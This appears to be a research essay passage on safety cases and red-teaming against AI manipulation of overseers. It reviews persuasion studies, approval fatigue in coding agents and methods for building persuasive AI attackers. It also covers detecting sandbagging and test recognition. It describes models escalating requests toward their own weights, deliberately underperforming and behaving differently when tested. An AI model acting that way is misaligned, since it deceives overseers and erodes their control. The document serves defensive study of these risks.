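In a hypothetical scenario from Dassanayake and colleagues, a patient model escalates its requests in small steps, asking first for wider access and eventually for access to its own weights. The closest measurement of this tactic comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising experiment, in which people rated AI 12.6 points higher than professional canvassers on "commitment escalation". They also rated AI higher on the six other techniques in the questionnaire, so the ratings may show only that they felt convinced.

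### A week of daily messages

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance fraud by comparing an AI with human partners over seven days of platonic conversation. Volunteers, mostly from a university community, texted each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o and instructed to deny being an AI. The other was a person with six hours of training. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

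The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI more than the humans (p = 0.007). The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust and felt connection. It also scored higher on reliability, but that difference was not statistically significant. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) to install its app, and the humans persuaded 18% (about four).

With so few people, both percentages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are about 24% to 68% for the AI and 5% to 40% for the humans. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but since every participant received both requests, that depends on how many people complied with both. An exact two-sided test gives p = 0.03 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and 0.07 or more if even one of them did not.

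Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. If none of them would have installed either app, the installation rates would fall to 31% and 13%. The apps also differed, with the AI recommending a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, so it had more contact with them as well as more of their trust. The extra contact doesn't make the result less worrying for a safety case, because a model that draws people into more conversation has more chances to influence them.

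Nobody received the request on the first day, so the study can't show that a week of building trust made people more likely to agree. It does show that an AI from early 2025 could keep up a relationship for a week and win more trust than briefly trained humans, at least among people who thought it was human, which overseers would not. A developer who still wanted to use the compliance rate in an upper bound would use 68%, and that figure would apply only to a harmless request.

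### Whether persuasion lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their experiments. In the three experiments on political opinions, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants rated their views again, a median of ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the fundraising experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

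The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and nearly a third of participants in the opinion experiments did not return. But people returned at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a human, so AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points is probably real.

This can be read as reassuring, because AI lost about 85% of its persuasive effect. A model that persuaded an overseer in January would have little influence left by November. If the effects of single conversations fade this much, a system can't slowly change a company's culture just by making a good argument to each employee once.

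A system at work, though, can talk with the same person many times. If the effect faded at a steady rate, halving about every 3.6 months, it would lose only about 4% in a week. One conversation a week would then keep it close to full strength, even if repetition never added anything. The real decline was probably faster at first, but the effect would have little time to fade in someone who talks with the system every day.

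The effect of repeated conversations might compound, or people might tire of them. In the quiz experiment described earlier, Claude's influence weakened over just ten questions. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repetition sustains or compounds the effect.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked with the same model about the same subject, such as climate change, once a week for four weeks. They rated their trust in language models before each conversation and how far their opinion had changed after it. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, so the data may leave out many who disliked the experience, whereas an overseer who dislikes her company's model can't drop out so easily.

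### Emotional reliance

Someone who would miss a system has a reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. Several longer studies have measured this kind of attachment, mostly in people using chatbots for conversation.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People who used it longer each day were more emotionally dependent on it by the end, even after controlling for their dependence at the start. Among heavy users, conversations about non-personal subjects were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) treats this trial as the most direct evidence that dependence can grow out of routine use and not only from companion apps.

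That matters for overseers, whose conversations with a model are mostly about work. But the participants chose how long to talk, so dependence may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, while a developer who uses an agent for 20 hours a week spends about 45 times as long with it each working day.

Kirk and colleagues had more control over what people experienced. They adjusted one model to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and acted eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions started out 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but that lead shrank to 4 points.

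Sadness at the end of conversations, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones, even as people felt less understood. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, so it may not have been a steady trend. The results still suggest that a company can't rule out attachment by asking overseers whether they like the system. Making the system formal may not prevent attachment either, since the colder versions became more likeable over the month.

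In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed people for longer. A five-week experiment in 2024 had found no increase in dependence on AI. A year later, they surveyed 114 of its participants about problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with other parts of life. People who had been more strongly motivated to use AI, even for practical reasons, reported more problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties accounted for almost all of the link between practical motives and problematic use. The researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so they couldn't say how much it had grown.

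Strong attachment appears to be rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. At that rate, a company with 1,000 staff would still have one or two such people. These studies measured feelings and habits, but none tested whether an attached user would approve something she should refuse.

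### Developers and their coding agents

Software developers already supervise AI agents for months at a time, and their habits change with experience. According to the website jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users.

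Experienced users may supervise differently, letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. This works for visible mistakes but protects less against harmful actions that look routine. The comparison probably also exaggerates how much a person's trust grows, because people who distrust an agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions with it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a request, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

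Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is the best evidence that an attacker gains from choosing when to attack, but it has limits. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with its own automatic check. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. The decline happened within a single session, which suggests fatigue or habit and is weak evidence about trust built up over months. The safeguard was also weak throughout, since even fresh testers approved the dangerous command about 83% of the time.

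People do give some decisions more attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without a close look. Developers who were aware of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Developers were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether the habit grew with trust. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), no earlier study had examined how developers decide on individual permission requests as they come up.

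Long experience doesn't always make people less careful. Suh and colleagues describe a study in which Kobiella and others revisited a group of knowledge workers after a year and found that the workers had become more selective about using language models. Some overseers may become more selective too, but a safety case has to allow for those who don't.

### Slow recruitment by people

Human attackers often think it is worth taking time to gain a target's trust. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside organised fraud operations in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and gaining their trust, which could take weeks or months. Senior staff asked for money only after that. These groups care about profit, so they presumably wouldn't pay for all that work if a quick request earned as much.

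The XZ Utils case is closer to an overseer's situation. In March 2024, an engineer discovered a hidden back door in this widely used compression software. The person responsible, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent about two years doing useful work on the project and had become one of its maintainers, so a six-month trial would have found nothing wrong.

Cases like this show that slow recruitment can succeed, but not how often, because failed attempts and undiscovered successes rarely become public. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that models have probably been trained on a great deal of writing about how intelligence services recruit agents. A red team therefore shouldn't assume that a model would be impatient, though knowing the theory doesn't make a model good at recruitment.

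### Fifty developers for half a year

Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet tested a model using manipulation to pursue a goal such as disabling oversight. The nearest thing to a long test of overseers may be a study by Ehsan and others, which Suh and colleagues describe. It followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year. Nobody was trying to manipulate them, but the study found that early gains in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. If overseers in software lose judgement in the same way, they might be easier to mislead after months of working with a model than at the start.

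An AI developer who wants evidence about months of shared work may therefore have to produce it. Suppose 50 software engineers, who have agreed to unannounced tests, work with a red team's substitute for the model for 26 weeks, and none of them approves a harmful request. That makes 1,300 engineer-weeks without a failure. The 3/n rule then gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.23% per engineer-week, or 5.8% per engineer over the half-year.

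The trial supports only a modest claim, despite the small weekly figure. If each of the 50 developers had a 5.8% chance of giving way, another half-year like the first would have a 95% chance of at least one failure. Lowering the limit to 0.1% per developer would take a trial of about 3,000 developers.

The half-year figure is also more trustworthy than the weekly one. It treats each developer as a single observation, so it holds however the risk was spread over the 26 weeks. The weekly figure is an average, so applying it to week 40 assumes that the risk stays level, which it won't if trust makes people easier to manipulate. The table shows what the same clean trial implies for the next half-year under different assumptions.

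| How the weekly risk changes | Limit per developer, weeks 1–26 | Limit per developer, weeks 27–52 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays level | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Grows in proportion to weeks worked together | 5.8% | 16% |
| Grows with the square of weeks worked together | 5.8% | 33% |
| Stays at zero until the system acts in week 27 or later | 5.8% | No limit |

The second row comes from adding up the week numbers. Weeks 1 to 26 add up to 351 and weeks 27 to 52 add up to 1,027, so the second half-year has about 2.9 times the risk of the first. The trial gives no way to choose between the rows, because all four are consistent with 26 weeks in which nothing happened.

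The last row describes a patient attacker, and adding more people to the trial doesn't address that case, because all 50 developers would be working with copies of the same system. If one copy had a reason to wait, the others probably would too, so the 50 clean records would be closer to one independent observation than to 50.

A control evaluation can deal with part of this by requiring the red team to make its attempt before the trial ends. This gives 50 attempts, one per working relationship, with a limit of 5.8% per attempt. The weeks before the attempt build trust but don't count as extra trials. The red team can't add trials by trying every week, because a few clumsy requests would put the developer on guard.

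Testers could also measure whether waiting makes the request more likely to succeed, by randomly assigning some developers to receive it in week 2 and others in week 26. They would need about 190 developers in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%. Finding no increase would be reassuring about the first half-year, but applying that result to later weeks would still be a guess.

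The safest course is to limit the safety case to what the trial covered, the first 26 weeks that a person works with the system. After that, the company would have to end the relationship or reset it, for example by rotating staff or clearing the system's memory. Replacing the model every few months would limit how long any one version could wait before trying to manipulate staff. But staff may extend their trust to a new version with the same name, and the new version may inherit the old one's notes about them.

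Someone also has to play the attacker for all that time. If 50 developers each used the system for 20 hours a week, human red teamers would have to cover 1,000 hours a week. That is full-time work for 25 people, who would all have to write code as well and as fast as the model. The company could instead let the model do the ordinary work and have a red teamer take over only for the request. She would inherit the trust the model had built, but she would not have shaped the preceding months, and a sudden change in style might give her away. An AI attacker could do both the ordinary work and the request.

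## Using AI to generate the persuasion attempts

If people can't persuade as well as the model, or can't do so for 1,000 hours a week, a developer can use an AI system as the attacker. The stand-ins would still be people who had agreed to take part, but an AI would write some or all of the messages they received. Dassanayake and colleagues already assume something like this, since their red team usually trains a substitute model to manipulate.

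An AI attacker is faster than human persuaders, but an evaluation would still underestimate the risk if the attacker were badly prompted, poorly trained or outdated.

### Who writes the messages and who chooses them

The most cautious arrangement is for an AI to draft several replies and a person to choose one, discarding anything cruel or dangerous before a participant sees it. But reading drafts takes time, so the red team could keep the AI's length but would lose some of its speed. That could make the attempts less persuasive, because AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed.

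It is also unclear how good people are at picking the most persuasive reply. During their coaching, the debaters could see what AI would have written in their place, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that coaching improved the debaters' results by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). That experiment tested whether debaters could learn from AI, and nobody has tested whether they could choose well among its drafts. A developer could test this by sending the AI's first draft in a random half of conversations and the human's choice in the rest. If the human's choices did no better, she would be useful only as a safety check. Her results bound the risk from a system no more persuasive than the messages she sends, and the AI might have been more persuasive without her.

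A developer could instead have a different AI system, such as an open model trained for persuasion, generate all the persuasion attempts. Its results bound the risk from any model that is no more persuasive on the same kind of task, but a ranking on one task may not hold on another. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, had ten models try to reverse an AI target's attitude and, in a separate test, manipulate its vote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first at changing attitudes, with a success rate of 98.8%, but came seventh at manipulating votes, with 77.4%. Doubao-Seed-1.8 came last at changing attitudes but first at manipulating votes. These results are little evidence of how well the models would persuade humans, but they show that a developer could choose an attacker for its high score on one task and get a weak one for the task it needs to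 test.

A red team can match the model's skill most closely by having the model itself write the persuasion attempts. It has the same knowledge and writes at the same speed, so there is no gap to estimate if it does its best. But a model might deliberately hold back, and even one that doesn't may refuse the task. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracy theories. A red team would have to train such refusals away, and the modified copy might be more or less persuasive than the original. The result would also apply only to this model, not to its successor.

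### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question, which are the ones with 19 models that Simon describes. They had 42,357 individual participants, or 76,977 counting people again when they returned for another experiment. The models tried to change participants' opinions on 707 British political issues in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

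The researchers varied the model's size, its instructions, the information it was given about the listener, and its post-training. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on a large body of text.

| Change | Gain, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
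| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence, instead of only to persuade | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training open models on successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equal in size, so the difference in their persuasiveness probably comes from post-training. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* notes that seven months of changes to one model affected persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computation was predicted to. Among commercial models, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. A developer therefore can't show that an attacker is strong enough by showing that it is as large as the model being evaluated.

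Models told to connect the issue to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining the best settings. They trained a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination would be, used it to pick the 500 most promising conversations without looking at their results, and measured the effect in those conversations. It was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Among people who initially opposed the position, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2.

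A red team that used a typical setup would therefore have measured about three fifths of the persuasion that the same experiments showed was possible. The figures for opponents may be more relevant, because an overseer who should refuse a request will often oppose it from the start.

### How a reward model chooses replies

A reward model scores another model's outputs. To build one for persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations with known opinion changes to train a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. In later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

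This process makes the persuading model more persuasive without teaching it anything new, because its replies vary in quality and it no longer has to send the first one it writes. With this help, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used an estimated 50 times as much computation in its initial training.

A simple formula shows what the gain depends on. Suppose the possible replies at one turn differ in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of σ, in the bell-shaped pattern of a normal distribution. Suppose also that the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with the replies' true persuasiveness. Choosing the top-scoring reply out of k then gains, on average,

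r × σ × m(k)

where m(k) is the expected largest value among k random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.63 for 12 replies, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

If a model's replies are all much alike, σ is small and choosing among them gains little. The researchers suggest this is one reason the reward model helped commercial models less. They also think their results are probably a lower bound on what reward models can do, because all the candidates at each turn came from the same instructions. Candidates written under different instructions would have varied more. Better predictions would also increase the gain, which is proportional to r.

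The formula also shows why it matters whose reactions the reward model learns from. The models that Chen and colleagues tested did little better than chance at identifying which ChangeMyView replies had changed someone's mind. People responded more to new content and assertive language, while the models responded more to formatting and to replies that stayed close to the topic of the original post. If a developer trained the reward model on simulated people to save money, it might therefore give high scores to well-formatted replies that don't persuade real people. The resulting attacker would then look strong until it was tested on humans.

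### Training on persuasive text

Other researchers have trained the persuading model itself. According to *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that simulates listeners with different personalities, earlier teams taught models to imitate people or used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tried to separate the effects of different kinds of training. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already been modified to remove most of its tendency to refuse. They trained it first on conspiracy websites, which made it stop refusing to write persuasive text, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used pairs of arguments for the same claim, where one had moved readers further than the other, to teach it to prefer the stronger kind.

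Each of the 835 American participants read texts on ten political issues. All of a participant's texts came from the same source, which was the model at one stage of training, GPT-4 or a neutral source.

| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
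| The same model, then trained on pairs of arguments | 0.185 |

Training on persuasive arguments increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations. The last stage added almost nothing. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, despite having instructions to persuade and a profile of each reader. A developer who had used GPT-4 as the attacker might have concluded that these readers were hard to influence, although a much smaller model could persuade them.

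These results seem to contradict the *Science* experiments, in which training on successful conversations did nothing and choosing between better and worse replies helped. But Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that were already good at conversation, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues started with one that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so some of its improvement may have been recovery from that training. Dalmiere and colleagues also took their pairs of arguments from the same data as the previous stage, so the pairs may have added little new information. They didn't preregister the study, and they tested only written texts, not conversations. Together, the experiments show that training can make an attacker much more persuasive, but not which method will work on a given model, so a red team would have to try several.

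Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it more persuasive. Costello and colleagues asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. When arguing for the theory, a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards trained away raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100. The ordinary version, which was just as willing to argue for the theories, raised it by 11.9 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

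When the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points. A red team may want this rule to protect participants, but it could hide most of an attacker's persuasive power. The effect probably depends on the subject. In the *Science* experiments, telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, perhaps because most of the political positions had plenty of real evidence behind them. By contrast, 91% of the conspiracy theories were rated false in a fact-check. An attacker trying to convince an overseer that a harmful request is safe is also arguing for something false, so a rule against lying could make the measured risk much too low.

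### Comparing the attacker with the best people

A developer can start with the same head-to-head test it would use to compare human red teamers with the model, but replace the model with the AI attacker. If the attacker can't beat the best person available, the developer should use the person instead.

An attacker that persuades better than any human meets only a minimum standard, because the model being evaluated could be more persuasive still. Having that model attempt the same harmless task would measure the gap, but only if it did its best.

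### Charting results against effort

The developer can also keep improving the attacker and plot its success rate against effort, measured for example in hours of work, practice conversations, strategies tried or candidate replies per turn. If the success rate rises and then levels off, the developer can argue that the attacker is close to the limit of what this kind of persuasion can achieve.

This argument needs a task on which the attacker sometimes succeeds. If every version of the attacker fails to obtain a harmful approval, the chart is flat at zero whether the attacker is excellent or hopeless. The team then has to chart progress on an easier request, such as a harmless exception to a rule, and argue that an attacker at its best on that request is also at its best on the harmful one. The task can't be too easy either. In Liu and colleagues' tests with AI targets, six of the ten models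 changed attitudes more than 92% of the time, which left little room for a better attacker to score higher.

A small trial can also make steady progress look flat. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 40% of conversations and each round of work adds 2 percentage points. The team would need about 12,700 conversations with each version to have a 90% chance of detecting one round's improvement at 95% confidence. With 1,000 per version, most rounds would show no detectable gain. Versions five rounds apart would differ by 10 points, and about 515 conversations with each would give the same chance of detecting the difference. The team should therefore judge the trend over many rounds and not stop at the first one that shows no gain.

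The gains from some methods naturally level off. Generating 100 candidate replies instead of 20 takes five times as much computing, but by the formula above it increases the gain from choosing among them by only about a third. A chart of success against the number of replies would therefore flatten even if another method could persuade people much further.

### When a new strategy breaks the plateau

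A plateau shows the limit of the strategies the team has tried. METR (2024), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, similarly says in its guidance on evaluations that even after some effort to bring out a model's abilities, it isn't clear whether much stronger ones would appear under different circumstances.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen. The researchers had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People who agreed had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, the researchers compared eight strategies from the literature.

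Giving people information about the issue was the best strategy for increasing their support for the petition, but the worst for getting them to sign. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 points for a strategy that let the model combine all the others. Across the eight strategies, there was no significant correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing.

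A red team that used changes in opinion to guide its work would have settled on giving information, refined that approach until the results stopped improving, and reported a plateau. Its attacker would still have been 7.5 points worse at getting signatures than one using a strategy already in the literature. To avoid this, the team should measure the act the safety case is about, or a harmless version of it, instead of changes in opinion.

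There may be a real limit to what a short conversation can achieve. All eight strategies worked, and their effects on signing were fairly close together. The researchers suggest that the main obstacle to changing behaviour may be getting people to engage, rather than finding the right technique. If so, a plateau across many strategies is better evidence of a limit than a plateau within one. But that limit would apply only to conversations like those tested, not to a model that has months to persuade someone.

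A developer can estimate how many strategies its red team has missed by giving the same task to two teams that don't communicate. Suppose each finds 20 strategies that work, and 16 appear on both lists. Each team has found 80% of the other's strategies, which suggests that each has found about 80% of all the strategies that work. That puts the total at about 25, of which the two teams have together found 24. If only 4 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, with 64 still undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams don't tend to miss the same strategies. Two teams using the same AI model probably would, and the estimate of what they had missed would then be too low.

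### The hazards of building a persuasive attacker

A red team that succeeds has built a system that can manipulate the developer's overseers and that draws on inside knowledge of the developer's safeguards. The developer has to guard that system at least as carefully as the model it is testing. A small attack model is harder to guard because it is easier to steal and to use, since many small open models can run on a laptop.

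The records are also a hazard, because conversations labelled with their results can be used to train a reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations from their contest with experts but withheld the rest, partly for privacy and partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. Costello and colleagues, by contrast, put all the conversations from their first experiment online. Withholding records is harder in a safety case, because reviewers need to see which attacks the red team tried. The developer could let them read the records on its premises without releasing copies.

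Participants bear some of the risk too. In the conspiracy experiments, people who had talked with a model that misled them trusted AI more afterward and believed more strongly in theories the conversation had not covered. The researchers then told them about the deception and used a second AI conversation to correct the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is good evidence that a careful debriefing can reverse a false belief, at least right after a single conversation. The effects might be harder to undo if an attacker had spent months befriending someone.

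Ethical review should be stricter for these studies than for ordinary surveys. Dalmiere and colleagues did not submit theirs to a review board because, they said, it only involved questionnaires. They obtained consent and debriefed everyone, but the questionnaires came with texts from a model they had trained on conspiracy websites to change people's minds.

### Keeping up with the next model

An attacker built from today's model may be too weak to represent the next one. In the *Science* experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6. If a developer had used an attacker built from the older version to test safeguards against the newer one, the model would have been over a third more persuasive than its red team. A new version can therefore require a new attacker, or at least a new comparison with the old attacker, even if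 the model's name is unchanged.

Starting again each time would be slow. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations behind the reward model took about 8,400 hours of participants' time. If a developer's own engineers had to produce as many while handling mock access requests, it would take them nearly five person-years.

Reusing the reward model would be much cheaper, and it can work. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on conversations with GPT-4o and then used it to choose replies for other models. But it helped least with the commercial models, which most resemble those a developer would need to test.

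## Checking that an AI red team did its best

A developer can avoid using an outdated attacker by having the model under evaluation attack its own safeguards. But the developer is then asking a model suspected of wanting to manipulate its overseers to show how well it can do so. The model could deceive the testers by doing badly on purpose, known as sandbagging, and Dassanayake and colleagues point out that this is itself a form of manipulation. The models that are best at manipulating people may therefore also be best at hiding that ability.

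A poor result should reassure the developer less the more often a skilled model would hold back. Suppose an unskilled model would always do badly, and the developer starts out 80% sure that the model is a skilled manipulator. If a skilled model would hold back 10% of the time and otherwise do well, a poor result still leaves a 29% chance that the model is skilled. If a skilled model would always hold back, the chance stays at 80%.

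### Refusal and reluctance

A model may also do badly because its safety training makes it refuse. The usual check is to test a "helpful-only" version, as Anthropic did for influence campaigns. This takes extra training and leaves the developer with another dangerous system to guard.

The check assumes that a reluctant model refuses openly. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that training against open refusals could produce a model that accepts the task and quietly does it badly. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks a model might underperform out of reluctance to behave dishonestly, or in order to be deployed or face less monitoring. Underperforming for either reason would make the measured risk too low.

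### A blind test of the testers

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether evaluators could tell when a model was withholding effort. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on at least one task. Another team, which didn't know how many were withholding effort, spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

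The evaluators classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they judged fit for deployment was withholding effort. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. The exercise shows that a careful team can fail badly, but it was too small to give a reliable detection rate.

One of the honest models was a copy of a small model, padded to look larger, so the evaluators expected more from it and mistook its weakness for withheld effort. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that testers have to judge effort against an ability they may not know. This is especially hard for persuasion, because a model's size is a poor guide to how persuasive it can be.

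### Further training on the task

Training was much better at removing underperformance than at identifying it. When Taylor and colleagues trained the two withholding models on a single correct example from a task, both recovered their full performance on that task. Training against refusals didn't do this, and examples from other tasks didn't reliably help when a model withheld effort on only one task. So a developer can't assume that training a model to argue about politics would bring out its full ability to manipulate an engineer.

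Training sometimes improved the honest models too, by 10 percentage points in one case. That makes it harder to identify the models that are holding back, but it isn't a problem for an upper bound, because the developer can use the higher score.

The type of training matters. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models built to withhold effort could resist reinforcement learning, which depends on a model's own attempts. Training on good examples restored their performance, even when a smaller model had written the examples. In both studies, researchers had deliberately trained the models to underperform. A model that started underperforming on its own might be easier or harder to correct.

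### Why persuasion is a harder case

These experiments mostly used tasks with clear right answers, such as coding problems that a computer can mark in seconds. Measuring persuasion is slower and noisier.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether training has increased a model's effect on opinions by 2 points out of 100. Assume that each participant talks with only one version of the model, and that opinion changes vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 20 points. To have a 90% chance of detecting the improvement at 95% confidence, the number of conversations needed with each version is:

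2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × 20² / 2² ≈ 2,100

The two versions together would need 4,200 conversations, or 980 hours at 14 minutes each. If the standard deviation were 30 points, they would need about 9,400 conversations. Measuring a yes-or-no decision can take several times as many.

Those conversations only measure whether the training worked. Reinforcement learning would also need people throughout training. One of Jang and colleagues' runs lasted more than 500 steps. With 64 conversations per step, 500 steps would take 32,000 conversations, or nearly 7,500 hours. Paying participants £10 an hour would cost about £75,000, which a large AI company could afford. If its own engineers took part instead, they would spend a combined total of more than four working years on the conversations.

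Training on examples could need fewer conversations, but the developer has to know which examples are good. This is harder to judge for persuasion than for programming, where code that passes thorough tests probably works. A conversation that ends in agreement may have been a weak attempt on someone who was easy to persuade. Suppose the true persuasiveness of conversations has a standard deviation of 5 points, and differences between listeners add noise with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the developer picked the 10% of conversations with the largest changes of opinion, those conversations would be only about 2 points more persuasive than average.

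Another check is to add random noise to the model's weights. Dassanayake and colleagues explain that a model doing its best should get gradually worse, while one withholding effort may improve at first, because the noise disrupts the withholding before it damages the skill. Jang and colleagues saw this pattern in coding, using three random variations at each of 31 noise levels. At 2,100 conversations per variation, the same check for persuasion would take about 195,000 conversations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that more targeted changes inside a model can also bring out withheld ability, with little effect on honest performance. Checking whether these changes worked for persuasion would still require people.

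### Whether the model recognises the test

Testers can also give the model the same task in settings that vary in how much they look like a test. If it does better when the setting looks real, it may have been holding back in the others. This works only if the model can't recognise the more realistic setting as a test too.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The scores are accurate only if the models answered honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested.

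Recognising a test can affect a model's results in unexpected ways. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real coding work. Depending on the model, they voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones. All six did worse in the test than in the real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

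The test measured whether models respected warnings. Models succeeded in 61% of the runs where they correctly guessed this, but in only 23% of those where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. A model can therefore do badly because it has misunderstood what the testers want. In a persuasion test, it might assume that it should hold back.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), however, cites work by Knecht and others in which voicing suspicion of a test had little effect on a model's behaviour. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced such suspicions so often. Anthropic says that choosing only transcripts without voiced suspicions is "far from enough" to rule out subtler awareness.

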